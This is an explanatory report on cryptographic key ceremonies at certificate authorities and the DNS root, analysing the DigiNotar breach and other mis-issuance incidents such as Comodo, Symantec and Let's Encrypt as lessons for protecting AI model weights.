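# Certificate authority and DNSSEC root key ceremony incidents, and their lessons for guarding AI model weights

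## What is a key ceremony, and what is it meant to protect?

A key ceremony is a formal procedure in which several people together create, use, move or destroy a cryptographic key, following a written script while cameras record them and witnesses watch. The best-known ceremonies are those of certificate authorities (CAs), the companies and public bodies that vouch for the identity of websites, and of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system and holds the key at the top of it. A thief with one of these keys could impersonate a great many websites. Developers of AI models have a related worry about model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

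### Signatures, certificates and the chain to the root

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and signs with it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key made the signature and that the data hasn't changed since. The check doesn't show who used the private key or whether they should have signed the data, and most of the trouble at CAs comes from signatures that should not have been made.

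Anyone can publish a public key and claim that it belongs to a bank. Certificates help people detect such false claims. A certificate is a document, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that ties a public key to a name. Before signing, the CA checks that the applicant controls the domain name. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the CA's signature, checks that the name matches, and makes the site prove that it holds the corresponding private key. Signing a certificate that the CA's own rules or the industry's rules forbid is called mis-issuance. If such a certificate pairs a bank's name with a criminal's key, and the criminal can redirect the victim's traffic, the criminal's site will pass all of the browser's checks.

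A CA uses its most important key, the root key, to sign certificates for a few subordinate keys, and these issuing keys sign the certificates of websites. The browser follows the signatures from the website's certificate to the issuing key and then to a root certificate, which is self-signed and which the browser already has. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules that CAs and browser makers write together, limit a root key to a few jobs, chiefly signing the certificates of subordinate CAs. An authorised person must also give a direct command each time the root key signs a certificate.

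The rules for everyday certificates favor automation. Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), routine issuance and renewal should not involve human input, apart from checks of identity or business documents. From March 2027, every subordinate CA that Chrome trusts must support automated issuance. A website certificate issued today may last at most 200 days, and the limit falls to 47 days in March 2029, which will make renewing by hand less practical. An issuing key is therefore normally accessible to a networked machine that can sign at any hour, while the root key stays offline.

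### Revocation, and who decides which CAs to trust

When a certificate turns out to be bad, the CA revokes it by adding it to a signed public list or by reporting it as revoked in response to status queries. The CA/Browser Forum requires the CA to do this within 24 hours of learning that the website's private key was compromised or that the CA's check of who controls the domain was unreliable. The CA has five days if it learns that it issued the certificate against the rules, and seven days to revoke the certificate of a compromised subordinate CA.

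Revocation helps only if the visitor's software checks for it, which the Forum recommends but does not require. A CA also can't revoke a certificate it doesn't know it signed.

A root certificate has no parent that could revoke it, so it is up to software makers to stop trusting it. Companies such as Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, keep a list, called a root store, of the root certificates their software trusts. CAs have to follow the Forum's rules in practice because these companies adopt and enforce them. Google's test for keeping a root is whether its value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of including it.

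Browser makers can withdraw trust from a CA gradually, so that its customers' websites don't all break at once. In the Chrome Root Program's *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025), Google wrote that a year of worrying behaviour had lowered its confidence in certain CAs. From version 139, Chrome would by default stop trusting their new certificates but still accept those that had appeared by 31 July 2025 in the public logs known as Certificate Transparency. Google is also phasing out roots whose keys are more than 15 years old, even if there has been no incident, and Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* sets the same limit for website certificates.

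### DNSSEC and the key at the top of the naming system

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. It was designed without a way to prove that an answer was genuine, so an attacker between a user and the DNS could substitute a false address. The DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add digital signatures to the answers.

The DNS is a tree of zones. The root zone lists the top-level domains, such as .org, and the .org zone lists the names registered under it. With DNSSEC, each zone signs its own data, and each parent zone also publishes a signed fingerprint of its child's key. A resolver, the server that looks up names for users, can then use the root's key to verify the key of .org, that key to verify the key of example.org, and that key to verify the address.

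The root zone is the exception because it has no parent zone to authenticate its key. Whoever maintains a resolver or its software must install the root's public key in advance as a "trust anchor". The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), the ICANN function that manages the root zone, publishes the current value in *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

The root zone uses two kinds of key. ICANN holds the key signing key (KSK), which signs only the zone's keys. Verisign, a US company, holds the zone signing key (ZSK), which signs all the other records whenever they change. The ZSK is much easier to replace, and Verisign changes it every three months. A KSK replacement, or rollover, requires every validating resolver to update its trust anchor. On 11 October 2026, the present KSK replaced one that had signed for exactly eight years.

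A stolen KSK would let an attacker sign a false ZSK and use it to forge answers for any name, at least for users whose DNS traffic the attacker could intercept. Losing access to the KSK is also dangerous, because its signatures expire and a typical ceremony produces enough for one quarter. If ICANN could not use the key again in time, validating resolvers would start to reject genuine data.

When DNSSEC validation fails, the resolver returns a general error code, SERVFAIL, instead of an address, so the browser never fetches the page and the site seems to be down. With an untrusted certificate, by contrast, Chrome may show a warning. SERVFAIL does not reveal whether the name exists, according to *Rolling the root key* (2026) by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. It also prompts the user's device to try another resolver if it has one. If that resolver does not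 validate, the user gets an answer, which may be genuine or forged.

### What the hardware does, and two ways to fail

CAs and ICANN keep their private keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that sign data without revealing the key. Many HSMs erase their keys if someone tries to open the device. The CA/Browser Forum requires CAs to use a device that has passed a recognised security evaluation, such as level 3 of the US government's FIPS 140 standard.

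Operators unlock a key in a hardware security module (HSM) with credentials such as smart cards. The key then stays active, and the HSM will sign what the connected software submits until somebody locks the key again. The software usually submits only a short digest of the certificate, so the HSM could not detect a suspicious website name even if it had a rule against one.

Suppose a CA keeps an issuing key in an HSM, and an employee takes home a copy of the key's encrypted backup, along with the credentials that decrypt it. This is a failure of custody, in which the secret has left its protected place. The employee can now sign certificates at home for as long as browsers trust the key, and those certificates won't appear in the CA's logs.

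Suppose instead that an intruder gains control of the server and requests a certificate in a bank's name, which the HSM signs. The key is still in the HSM, and a physical inspection would find nothing wrong. This is a failure of use, and the best-known case is the 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch CA. The intruder can no longer get certificates signed once the CA shuts them out, and the logs may list the ones they obtained, if they did not tamper with the logs.

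A bank's customer could not tell the employee's certificate from the intruder's, but the two failures require different repairs. After a failure of custody, the CA has to abandon the key, and every honest customer beneath it needs a new certificate. After a failure of use, the CA could in principle keep the key and revoke the false certificates one by one, but it needs a complete list of them. Without a reliable record of what the key signed, the CA may have to abandon it, as it would after a theft.

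The industry's terms do not sharply separate keeping a key secret from controlling its use. The CA/Browser Forum counts a private key as compromised if an unauthorised person has learned its value or has "had access to it". The second condition seems broad enough to cover some cases of unauthorised use, though the definition is not explicit about this. Other rules address use more clearly, such as the one that requires multi-factor login for every account that can directly cause the CA to issue a certificate.

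### The parts of a ceremony

Verisign says the word "ceremony" refers to formality and ritual, and that the purpose is to let participants witness the process and to produce the signatures. A full ceremony has six parts, which together guard against theft, dishonest insiders, honest mistakes, and later denial or doubt.

- A script. The organisers write out every step beforehand, and someone initials each one and notes the time as it happens. This is mostly a defence against error, since few people remember a long procedure that they carry out a few times a year. It also makes improvisation by an insider easier to spot, because everybody in the room can follow the same list.
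- Separated roles. The person at the keyboard is not the person who opens the safe, and neither holds the credentials that unlock the key, so a dishonest insider needs accomplices. At the DNS root the separation runs between organisations too. Before ICANN signs, a Verisign employee reads out a fingerprint of the file that Verisign sent, and the others compare it with the one on the screen. That check bears on use, because it can stop a perfectly well-guarded key from signing the wrong file.
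- A quorum. Any m of n designated holders (three of seven, say) must act together before anyone can use the key. A thief with one smart card gets nothing, and the spare holders allow for illness and lost cards. Collusion by m holders defeats it.
- A recording. Video makes it hard for a participant to deny later what they did, and it lets an honest operator answer an accusation.
- Outside witnesses. Staff may have reasons to overlook a colleague's shortcut that a visitor does not share. Witnesses can also do some checking of their own. At the root ceremony of May 2016 ICANN's staff retired an old version of the system disc, and an attendee whose account appeared with the Internet Society (2016) took one of the discarded copies. The attendee computed its checksum, a short value that changes if the contents change, and found the same one that the record of the seventh ceremony gave. The account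 is careful about its limits: two discs had been in use, and the attendee had taken only one.
- A published record. ICANN puts video of its root ceremonies online, so that people who were not in the room need not rely on the word of those who were.

Several of these parts do little to prevent theft between ceremonies, when the safes, the guards and the HSM protect the key. The ceremony protects the key when people must take it out of its usual safeguards, which is also when an insider has the best chance to compromise it.

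### Where the practice came from

Before the web existed, banks and military cryptographers had long required two people to handle sensitive keys, and had split secrets so that no single person knew the whole. Commercial CAs adopted these practices, mostly in private, and it is hard to say who held the first ceremony under that name. The public model dates from June 2010, when ICANN generated the first KSK for the DNS root at Culpeper, Virginia. According to ICANN (2010), the participants followed an extremely detailed checklist while three cameras filmed. ICANN kept the unedited footage and the participants' legal attestations as evidence for an outside audit. It has normally held about four ceremonies a year since then, and IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists the sixty-second for August 2026.

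The ceremony is now partly compulsory for CAs. To create a root key, a CA must follow a script and either film the whole process or have a qualified auditor watch it. The auditor must then report on whether the CA followed its procedure. The same rules apply when the CA creates a subordinate key that an unaffiliated organisation will operate. For subordinate keys that the CA will operate itself, the script and the auditor or film are only recommended, but control by more than one person and a log are still mandatory. The rules don't require the CA to publish the film.

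Many of the keys that sign websites' certificates therefore get the lighter treatment. Even a CA that gives its issuing key the full ceremony does so when it creates the key, and perhaps again when it backs up or destroys it. In between, the key may sign thousands of certificates a day with no quorum and nobody watching. At the DNS root, people gather in a room every time the KSK is used, so the ceremony covers the key's use as well as its custody.

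## What failed at DigiNotar in 2011?

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that notaries started in 1998. Browsers trusted the certificates it sold to websites. It also issued certificates for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and it supplied PKIoverheid, the Dutch state's certificate system, which was used for registering vehicles and property. In July 2011 an intruder used DigiNotar's keys to sign several hundred certificates in other organisations' names. In August someone used one of them to intercept traffic to Google, mostly from users in Iran.

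Most of what is known about the case comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar called in on 30 August. Prins (2011) published its preliminary findings six days later in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) gave the full account in *Black Tulip* after copying the disks of 265 systems. They warn that some of their evidence comes from machines the intruder had controlled.

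### The course of the break-in

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder breaks into two web servers at the outer edge of DigiNotar's network |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the network segment that holds the CA servers |
| 2 July | First attempts to sign certificates |
| 10 July | First success; the intruder has 283 rogue certificates by midnight |
| 18 July | Another 124 |
| 19 July | DigiNotar discovers rogue certificates and starts revoking them |
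| 20 July | A last burst of 124 |
| 4 August | Mass interception of Google traffic begins in Iran |
| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran posts a browser warning on a public forum |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate behind the attack |
| 3 September | The Dutch state withdraws its trust and takes over DigiNotar's operations |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

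The intruder got in through web servers running an old version of a website package with known security holes. The intruder then moved to the office network and on to the segment with the CA servers, which had no direct connection to the internet. Purpose-built tools relayed remote desktop sessions through the machines in between, so the intruder could control a CA server's desktop from outside. Hoogstraaten and colleagues did not determine how the intruder crossed into the CA segment, because they did not examine the workstation where the first suspicious traffic in that segment originated.

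Signing certificates took the intruder longer. The intruder probably crashed a program on the server that managed the root keys, and seems to have re-run old certificate requests on another server outside office hours. The intruder first succeeded shortly after 1 p.m. on Sunday 10 July, with a certificate valid for every subdomain of google.com. One script the intruder left behind contained a personal message with a phrase that had also appeared after the March break-in at Comodo, another CA.

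### Why the room, the HSM and the smartcards did not stop it

DigiNotar kept its CA servers and HSM in a room that staff entered with a hand scan and a PIN, after passing through an outer room with interlocking doors. Firewalls divided the network into 24 internal segments. The HSM held the private keys, and an authorised employee had to insert a smartcard and type a PIN to unlock one. Two people had to approve each certificate request.

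The room only protected against physical entry, and the network segments were less separate than they looked. The firewall had 156 rules, many of them exceptions, and all the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, a group of machines administered together. By the night of 1 July, the intruder was using that domain's administrator rights. The investigators also found one administrator's scrambled password on a compromised web server, and it was weak enough to crack by trial and error.

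DigiNotar's two-person rule failed because it was enforced only before requests reached the CA server. Staff approved requests in a back-office program, then an employee sent each approved request to a CA server, which signed it automatically. There was no check at the CA server, or at the HSM behind it, that two people had agreed, so an intruder who controlled the CA server could bypass the rule. For unusual certificates, DigiNotar had a manual process in which a colleague had to let the operator into the secured room and another person verified the request. The intruder avoided the door by using a remote session, and also wrote scripts that controlled the CA software directly.

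Nobody has produced evidence that a private key left the HSM. The intruder didn't need to extract one, because an active key signs whatever the CA software submits. Hoogstraaten and colleagues note that controlling a CA server was not enough to issue a certificate, since the matching key also had to be active.

The investigators concluded from the revocation lists that the keys of 62 CAs were always active. A CA signs its list of revoked certificates with its own key, so a list that appears on schedule, without human help, shows that the key was unlocked at the time. Six of the eight CA servers produced such lists automatically for these 62 CAs, 27 of which were on a test server.

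One of the 62 was the DigiNotar Root CA. Root keys are normally kept offline, but this one was signing on a schedule from a server that the intruder had reached over the network. In the early hours of 2 July, the intruder spent about 15 minutes in that server's certificate-management pages and opened the form for requesting a CA certificate. The investigators found no rogue certificates in the server's logs, but they did find seven serial numbers there that matched no certificate DigiNotar knew of.

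It is unclear how staff left so many keys unlocked. The investigators write that a key could be used only while its smartcard was in the HSM, which would mean cards stayed in the device for weeks. But they also list the exact method of activation among their unanswered questions, so the HSM may have kept keys unlocked after the cards were removed.

The intruder may also have tried to bypass the CA software and access the HSM directly. A certificate signed that way might have left no entry in the CA software's logs. On one server, some of the HSM's driver files had odd timestamps from the night of 2 July. The files matched the manufacturer's checksums when they were investigated, but the intruder could have replaced them and later restored the originals. Fox-IT did not pursue the question.

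DigiNotar failed to control how its keys were used, though the HSM seems to have kept them from being extracted.

### Why nobody could list what the keys had signed

A complete list of the rogue certificates would have allowed DigiNotar to keep its keys, but it could not make one. The CA software stored its logs on servers that the intruder controlled. DigiNotar sent its web load balancer's logs to a central log server, but not the logs of the CA servers or the HSM. The HSM kept its own log only briefly and lost it whenever it was powered off, as it had been before Fox-IT arrived. Its manufacturer recommends storing the log elsewhere.

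The intruder tampered with DigiNotar's records. The logs recorded more rogue certificates than the CA software's database, so somebody had deleted entries from the database. On the server for government certificates, logging stopped for eight hours on the night of 2 July. Investigators found the serial number of the Google certificate used in Iran only in a database file that they recovered after it had been removed from the server. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that they could draw only tentative findings from suspicious log entries, and none from the absence of such entries. The firewall's logs, which were on a separate machine, contained about 113 million records and helped investigators reconstruct a good part of the timeline.

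The investigators counted 531 rogue certificates, 446 from the server that handled public website certificates and 85 from one that hosted CAs for important clients. They identified these certificates by their implausible names. For example, 25 were for the CIA's website, 22 were for Skype's domain, and 187 had "Root CA" in the name, as if they belonged to other CAs. The count is a minimum because this method could have missed a rogue certificate with an ordinary name, such as one for a small Dutch firm.

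Even the known rogue certificates were hard to revoke. A revocation list identifies certificates by serial number, but the logs recorded the name on each certificate, not its serial number. Fox-IT recovered 332 of the certificates from the databases, and the Gmail user's forum post supplied one more. The serial numbers of the other 198 remained unknown. Four servers also held 236 serial numbers that matched no log entry or recovered certificate. Some may have come from software errors or abandoned requests, but DigiNotar revoked all 236 as a precaution.

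Fox-IT worked around this by listing the good certificates instead of the bad ones. Until then, DigiNotar's server had returned "good" to browsers' status queries for any serial number that wasn't on its revoked list, as the standard prescribed. In August it returned "good" for the rogue Google certificate 654,313 times. From 1 September it returned "revoked" for any serial number missing from the back-office records. This dealt with the 198, at least for software that checked certificate status.

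Checking serial numbers against a list of good ones could not reliably catch forged certificates. The investigators thought the CA software might be able to produce a certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one but a different public key, and such a certificate would pass the check. The intruder could also have backed up the logs and databases, issued certificates, and then restored the backup to erase the record. Since nobody could exclude either possibility, nobody could trust even a certificate that seemed to date from before the break-in. Industry standards require revocation on mere suspicion that a CA's key is compromised, so DigiNotar's CAs had to be revoked.

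The investigators ruled out signing by only one set of CA keys, those for a payment company called CCV. The intruder had compromised the server for these CAs as thoroughly as the others and had installed a password-cracking tool on it, but DigiNotar reported that the smartcard for the keys had been in a vault throughout. The CAs' logs also showed no activity for the whole period, but an empty log on a compromised server is weak evidence, so the finding depended on DigiNotar's statement about the smartcard.

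DigiNotar had no record of when anyone had inserted or removed a card for the other keys, though a sheet of paper by the HSM would have been enough to keep one. Hoogstraaten and colleagues say that such an offline record could have shown that a given CA had not been open to abuse.

An accurate card record would probably have helped less than it sounds. On six of the eight servers, the automatic revocation lists already showed that keys were unlocked, and for those keys the record would only have confirmed this. It might have ruled out misuse of the CAs on the server for taxi drivers' certificates, where no automatic lists appeared, and of some individual keys elsewhere. Such a record is valuable for keys that their owners lock most of the time, and DigiNotar seems to have had few of those.

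### How the fraud came to light

DigiNotar had a daily automated test that compared the certificates its CAs had issued with its back-office records. The test had stopped working on a date the investigators do not give. When staff restored it on 19 July, it immediately flagged certificates with no matching customer record, which the intruder had been issuing for nine days.

The test was a good idea, and if it had been running on 10 July, DigiNotar might have known within a day. But it could only flag certificates that still appeared in the CA's database, and when DigiNotar later searched its software for the Google certificate, it found no trace. To revoke the certificate, staff had to create a second one with the same serial number and revoke that.

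On 19 July DigiNotar revoked the rogue certificates it had found, and it revoked more on 21 and 27 July. An outside security firm reported on 27 July that the intruder had compromised a web server and a CA server. Fox-IT later found that the intruder had compromised all eight CA servers. On 28 July staff discovered that someone at an Iranian IP address had been checking the validity of a rogue certificate. At the end of the month the company believed it had the incident under control, and it had told neither its customers nor the public.

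The first check on the Google certificate came on 30 July, from an address that the investigators had already linked to the intruder, and the checks multiplied from 4 August. By the time DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, checks had come from 298,140 different internet addresses, and Fox-IT placed 95% of them in Iran. A sample of the rest consisted mainly of proxies and similar relays, which people in Iran could have been using. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since many people can share an address, one person can use several, and some older browsers never made these checks. The attacker could have stolen the Gmail password and mailbox contents of anyone whose connection they diverted.

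Fox-IT's best guess is that the attacker planted false answers in DNS servers, which sent people trying to reach Google to the attacker's machines. Their browsers then accepted the false certificate. DNSSEC is designed to detect this kind of DNS forgery.

Chrome rejected the fraudulent Google certificate because Google had built an extra check into the browser for certificates in its own name, which applied even if a trusted CA had signed them. On 28 August a customer of an Iranian internet provider asked on a Google support forum why Chrome was blocking Gmail, and others reported the same problem. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar the next day.

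DigiNotar's own search missed the certificate that did the damage, which was discovered through a victim's browser. This was partly luck, because the attacker had picked the one company whose name Chrome checked in this way, and some of the victims happened to use Chrome. DigiNotar's server also received checks on several unexplained serial numbers, in much smaller quantities, and the investigators think it plausible that other certificates were used in smaller attacks that nobody reported.

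### Forty days of silence, and the supervisors

Forty days passed between DigiNotar's discovery and the forum post. The mass interception began on 4 August, more than two weeks after the discovery. Had DigiNotar gone public in July, browser makers could have withdrawn trust before most of the victims were exposed. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists DigiNotar's failure to promptly report the attack to its customers or the authorities as the first of three major issues. It also says the eavesdropping lasted almost two months, but Fox-IT's later figures show mass use for less than four weeks.

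*De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review by the Dutch government's internal audit service, says outright that DigiNotar concealed the break-in. DigiNotar's contract required it to report serious incidents affecting PKIoverheid to Logius, the agency that ran the system.

By Friday 2 September Fox-IT could not rule out a compromise of the government certificates, and DigiNotar passed the findings to the Dutch government's computer emergency team. The next day the state publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and, by agreement with the company's owner, took over its operations. The state did not revoke the government certificates until 28 September. Officials did not know how many DigiNotar certificates each department held or which processes relied on them, and a sudden cut-off might have stopped public services. For the same reason, they persuaded Microsoft to delay an automatic update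 in the Netherlands by a week. Fox-IT also had to leave two machines unexamined because the tax administration needed them running.

Dirkx judges that the state acted quickly and well once it knew, helped by some luck, since the news came on a Friday and left a weekend to work in. The ministry responsible for PKIoverheid commissioned the review, so the praise calls for a little caution. The review's criticism of the period before the crisis deserves more weight.

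The supervisors relied on an accredited private auditor. A CA had to pass an audit before it could issue certificates, then a full one every three years, with partial reviews in between. All audits were announced in advance. DigiNotar's most recent audit report dated from March 2011, three months before the break-in. The telecoms regulator, OPTA, usually asked for the report each August and had not yet done so. The ministry assumed that DigiNotar kept its environments separate, and trusted the auditor on that as well. Some audits looked mainly at management procedures and others at the technical set-up, but the supervisors gave little weight to the difference.

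An earlier request from OPTA would not have revealed an intruder who had not yet broken in. It might have revealed unlocked root keys or logs on the wrong machines if the auditor had checked for them, but Dirkx does not report what the audit covered. Either way, the episode shows that a certificate authority can have all the weaknesses Fox-IT found even after a recent audit.

The Dutch Safety Board, an independent body that investigates disasters and accidents, examined the role of directors in a report published in June 2012. Plasterk (2012), *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, which sent parliament the government's reply, quotes the report's title, roughly "The DigiNotar incident: why digital security too seldom reaches the boardroom table" in English. According to the trade publication Computable, the Board found that some public bodies did not have their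 digital security in order. It regarded secure data traffic as a direct responsibility of their directors, but found that they were often too far removed from the subject to give any direction. The Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie, the inspectorate for security and justice, separately evaluated how the state's crisis organisation had performed.

### What Fox-IT left open

The ministry lost interest in the details once it knew the extent of the compromise, and the investigation stopped at that point. Hoogstraaten and colleagues list many unresolved questions, several of which concern the keys.

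- Could the CA software and the HSM start up unattended, and could someone restart them and activate keys remotely? Did the intruder try to change those settings? If a key could become active without a card, then a card in a vault would prove much less, and the clearance of the CCV keys would be in doubt.
- Could one smartcard unlock more than one key?
- Did the intruder use the CA software's own backup function to copy its databases?
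- Could the CA software detect that somebody had deleted a log file? RSA, its maker, shared nothing that Fox-IT could publish, so the investigators had to work out the software's behaviour by taking it apart.
- What had happened at DigiNotar's second site, which had its own CA servers and HSM? Fox-IT found suspicious connections from there but did not examine it thoroughly.
- Did the back-office database contain private keys or passwords?

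The second site and the database are where an undetected custody failure remains possible. No published evidence suggests one, but nobody investigated thoroughly enough to rule it out.

### Would a ceremony have helped?

Even if DigiNotar had generated every key in a ceremony, in front of an auditor and a camera, the intruder would still have found the same active keys in July 2011.

A ceremony for each use of the root key, as at the DNS root, would have helped. The key would have stayed locked while the intruder explored the server on 2 July, and DigiNotar would have had a dated, witnessed record to prove it. The intruder would still have issued the rogue certificates of 10 July, since subordinate keys signed them, but DigiNotar could then have revoked the CAs below the root and built new ones under it. Browser makers probably would not have accepted this after DigiNotar's forty days of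 silence.

The case is weaker for the issuing keys. The server for public website certificates held about 46,000 certificates in its database, and no quorum could have met for each one. At most, DigiNotar could have unlocked the keys each morning and locked them each night. That would have had some effect, because the first 283 rogue certificates date from a Sunday. It would not have stopped the batch that the intruder issued at about 4:20 p.m. on Monday 18 July. Hoogstraaten and colleagues note that an intruder on a CA server could wait until staff activated a key for its proper purpose. This intruder had been on the servers since 1 July and seems to have been willing to wait.

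DigiNotar could have placed its human check where the DNS root ceremonies do, immediately before signing. At the DNS root, people compare the file's fingerprint just before the key signs it. DigiNotar's two approvers reviewed a request in one program, but a different machine controlled what the HSM signed. If the HSM itself had refused to sign requests without two people's approvals, it would have closed that gap without anyone having to meet in person. The approvers would still have needed devices outside the intruder's control, which was extensive.

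A key ceremony also doesn't oblige a company to disclose a breach. Outside witnesses learn only about the events the company invites them to, and none would have been invited to DigiNotar's server room on the Sunday in July when the attacker issued the rogue Google certificate. Apart from the attacker, the only people outside DigiNotar who had that certificate in August 2011 were those whose browsers had received it.

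## How have other certificate authorities issued certificates they should not have?

The DigiNotar intruder took over the CA's own servers, and few other CAs are known to have had a similar breach. More often, the servers worked as usual and the keys stayed in their HSMs, but a bad request got through because of something the CA had set up itself, such as a partner's account or a faulty check. Sometimes the company's own managers knowingly broke the rules.

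### Partners and staff who could order certificates

A CA can rely on a partner company, called a registration authority, to check applicants and then tell the CA to sign. On 15 March 2011 an attacker broke into the account of a registration authority for Comodo, a large CA, and ordered nine certificates. The targets included Google's mail site, the login pages of Microsoft and Yahoo, and Mozilla's site for browser add-ons. Comodo (2011) reported that the attacker had created a new user ID inside the account and seemed to have the list of targets ready.

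According to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), an internal check at Comodo caught the orders almost immediately, and Comodo revoked all nine certificates. It couldn't tell how many the attacker had collected, but it was sure of one, for Yahoo, because somebody had tested it on a site in Iran. By then, Comodo's status service already listed it as revoked. Comodo concluded that a state was probably responsible, mostly because the IP addresses were Iranian and the targets did not include banks. That evidence is thin, and a person claiming to be a lone Iranian hacker soon took credit online.

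Comodo stressed that nobody had compromised the keys in its HSMs. As far as anyone knows that is true, but the keys had still signed the certificates requested through the partner's account. A root key had signed the nine certificates directly, so browser makers couldn't block them by distrusting a subordinate CA. Distrusting the root would have broken the sites of honest customers, so they shipped updates that blocked the nine certificates individually.

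Symantec, one of the largest CAs of the 2010s, issued improper certificates first through its own staff and later through its partners. In September 2015, Google found in the Certificate Transparency logs a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. Symantec employees had issued it during testing, and the company dismissed them. Symantec's first audit reported 23 such test certificates. Google found more after a few minutes of searching the logs, and Symantec raised its count to 164 certificates for 76 domains whose owners had not authorized them, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016.

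In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer searched the logs and found Symantec certificates for example.com and for names containing "test". They came from the Korean company CrossCert, one of four partners that could check applicants and trigger signing on Symantec's systems. Symantec counted 127 bad certificates. Google wrote in March 2017 that the problem had grown to at least 30,000 certificates, which Symantec called exaggerated. Symantec seems to have counted only the certificates it knew to be wrong, while Google included those that rested on checks by partners Symantec had not properly supervised. DigiNotar's investigators had also had difficulty determining how many certificates were bad.

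An attacker can get into a CA through anyone there who handles orders. This happened to DigiCert, which had bought Symantec's certificate business, and the company discovered it in April 2026. The attacker began by sending a malicious file through the customer-support chat, according to the summary of DigiCert's final report in *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise* (NewMaxx, 2026). The attacker obtained 27 code-signing certificates, which identify the publisher of a program, and used them to sign a family of password-stealing malware. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates. Its own detection had missed the fraud, and an outside researcher alerted the company.

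### Customers who received the powers of a CA

Every certificate contains a field that determines whether its key may sign other certificates. This field should be set to no on a website's certificate. If the CA sets it to yes, the customer can issue certificates for any website, using a key that is probably stored on an ordinary server.

In August 2011 the Turkish CA TURKTRUST mistakenly gave two customers certificates that could be used to issue other certificates. It blamed certificate templates that staff had copied from a test system to the live one. One customer asked TURKTRUST to revoke its certificate before anything happened. The other, Ankara's public transport operator EGO, used its certificate on a mail server for more than a year. In December 2012 EGO moved the certificate and its key to a firewall that inspected encrypted traffic by producing a certificate for each site an employee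 visited. Normally only the organisation's own computers would accept such certificates, but these chained to TURKTRUST, so browsers on other computers would accept them too.

On 24 December Chrome detected and blocked one of them, for Google's domain, using the same built-in check that had exposed DigiNotar. Nobody has shown that EGO meant harm or knew what it had. Google disclosed the case in January 2013 and removed the special status that Chrome gave TURKTRUST's most strictly vetted certificates, but Chrome continued to accept TURKTRUST's other certificates.

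In March 2015, the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn domain and was then also a CA, deliberately gave an Egyptian company, MCS Holdings, the power to issue certificates by signing a short-lived subordinate CA certificate for it. By CNNIC's account, the contract allowed MCS to issue certificates only for domains that MCS had registered. MCS put the key into a proxy that intercepted its staff's traffic, and the proxy issued certificates for Google's domains. Chrome's check detected these certificates too.

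CNNIC relied on MCS to keep its word, but it could have enforced their contract technically. A subordinate CA's certificate can list the domains it may sign for, and browsers that support this feature reject certificates it signs for any other domain. MCS called the episode a human mistake during a test. Google and Mozilla decided within two weeks to stop trusting new certificates from CNNIC.

CNNIC and TURKTRUST seem to have kept custody of their root keys but used them to sign certificates they should not have. Each signature gave CA powers to another key held outside the CA's HSMs, so improper use of the root key led to something close to a custody failure one level down.

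### Checks that did not check

A domain owner can publish a Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record in the DNS, naming the CAs that may issue certificates for the domain. Every CA must check for this record before it signs. *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (Fotouhi Tehrani, Hiesgen and colleagues, 2024) classes CAA as prevention, as opposed to finding and revoking bad certificates afterwards. It argues that flaws in CAA's concept and operation undermine it, and mainly criticises the design. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues free certificates automatically, implemented CAA incorrectly.

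Let's Encrypt accepted a customer's proof of control over a domain for 30 days. If the CAA check was more than eight hours old, the software had to repeat it before signing. When a request contained ten domain names that needed a repeat check, the software picked one name and checked it ten times. Let's Encrypt could therefore issue a certificate for a domain whose owner had since added a CAA record forbidding it.

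The fault dated from July 2019. Staff confirmed it on 29 February 2020, after a user posted an odd error message on the support forum, and stopped all issuance within minutes. It affected 3,048,289 valid certificates, about 2.6% of the total. For 445 of them, the domain's CAA records at that time forbade Let's Encrypt to issue, and it prioritized those for revocation. Let's Encrypt revoked about 1.7 million certificates within the five days the rules allowed and then stopped, reasoning that revoking the rest would break many websites for little benefit, since its certificates last only 90 days.

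SSL.com, a commercial CA, had a much smaller but more dangerous bug in April 2025. One permitted way to prove control of a domain is to publish a contact e-mail address in the domain's DNS records and then confirm a code that the CA sends there. A researcher published an address at aliyun.com, a domain of the Chinese company Alibaba, as the contact for a test domain. After the researcher confirmed the code, SSL.com's software wrongly accepted the researcher as the controller of aliyun.com and issued a certificate for it. Anyone who could receive mail at a company's domain could have tried the same thing. SSL.com revoked that certificate and ten others, and it found no fraud behind the other ten.

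A year later SSL.com revoked 1.7 million certificates within 24 hours, as Wayne (2026), in *EJBCA*, reported to Mozilla's policy forum. CAs now have to repeat their domain checks from several places on the internet, because an attacker who diverts traffic near one place will probably not fool the others. A fault in SSL.com's vendor-supplied software let a check succeed on the remote results alone. HARICA, a Greek CA, had the same fault. SSL.com wrote in its *Compliance Update* (2026) that it had broken a policy but had found no incorrect validation, and Wayne considered the fast revocation a success. The number of certificates is a poor guide to danger here, because the 2026 fault has no known victim, while the 2025 fault affected only eleven certificates but could have given a stranger a working certificate for a large company.

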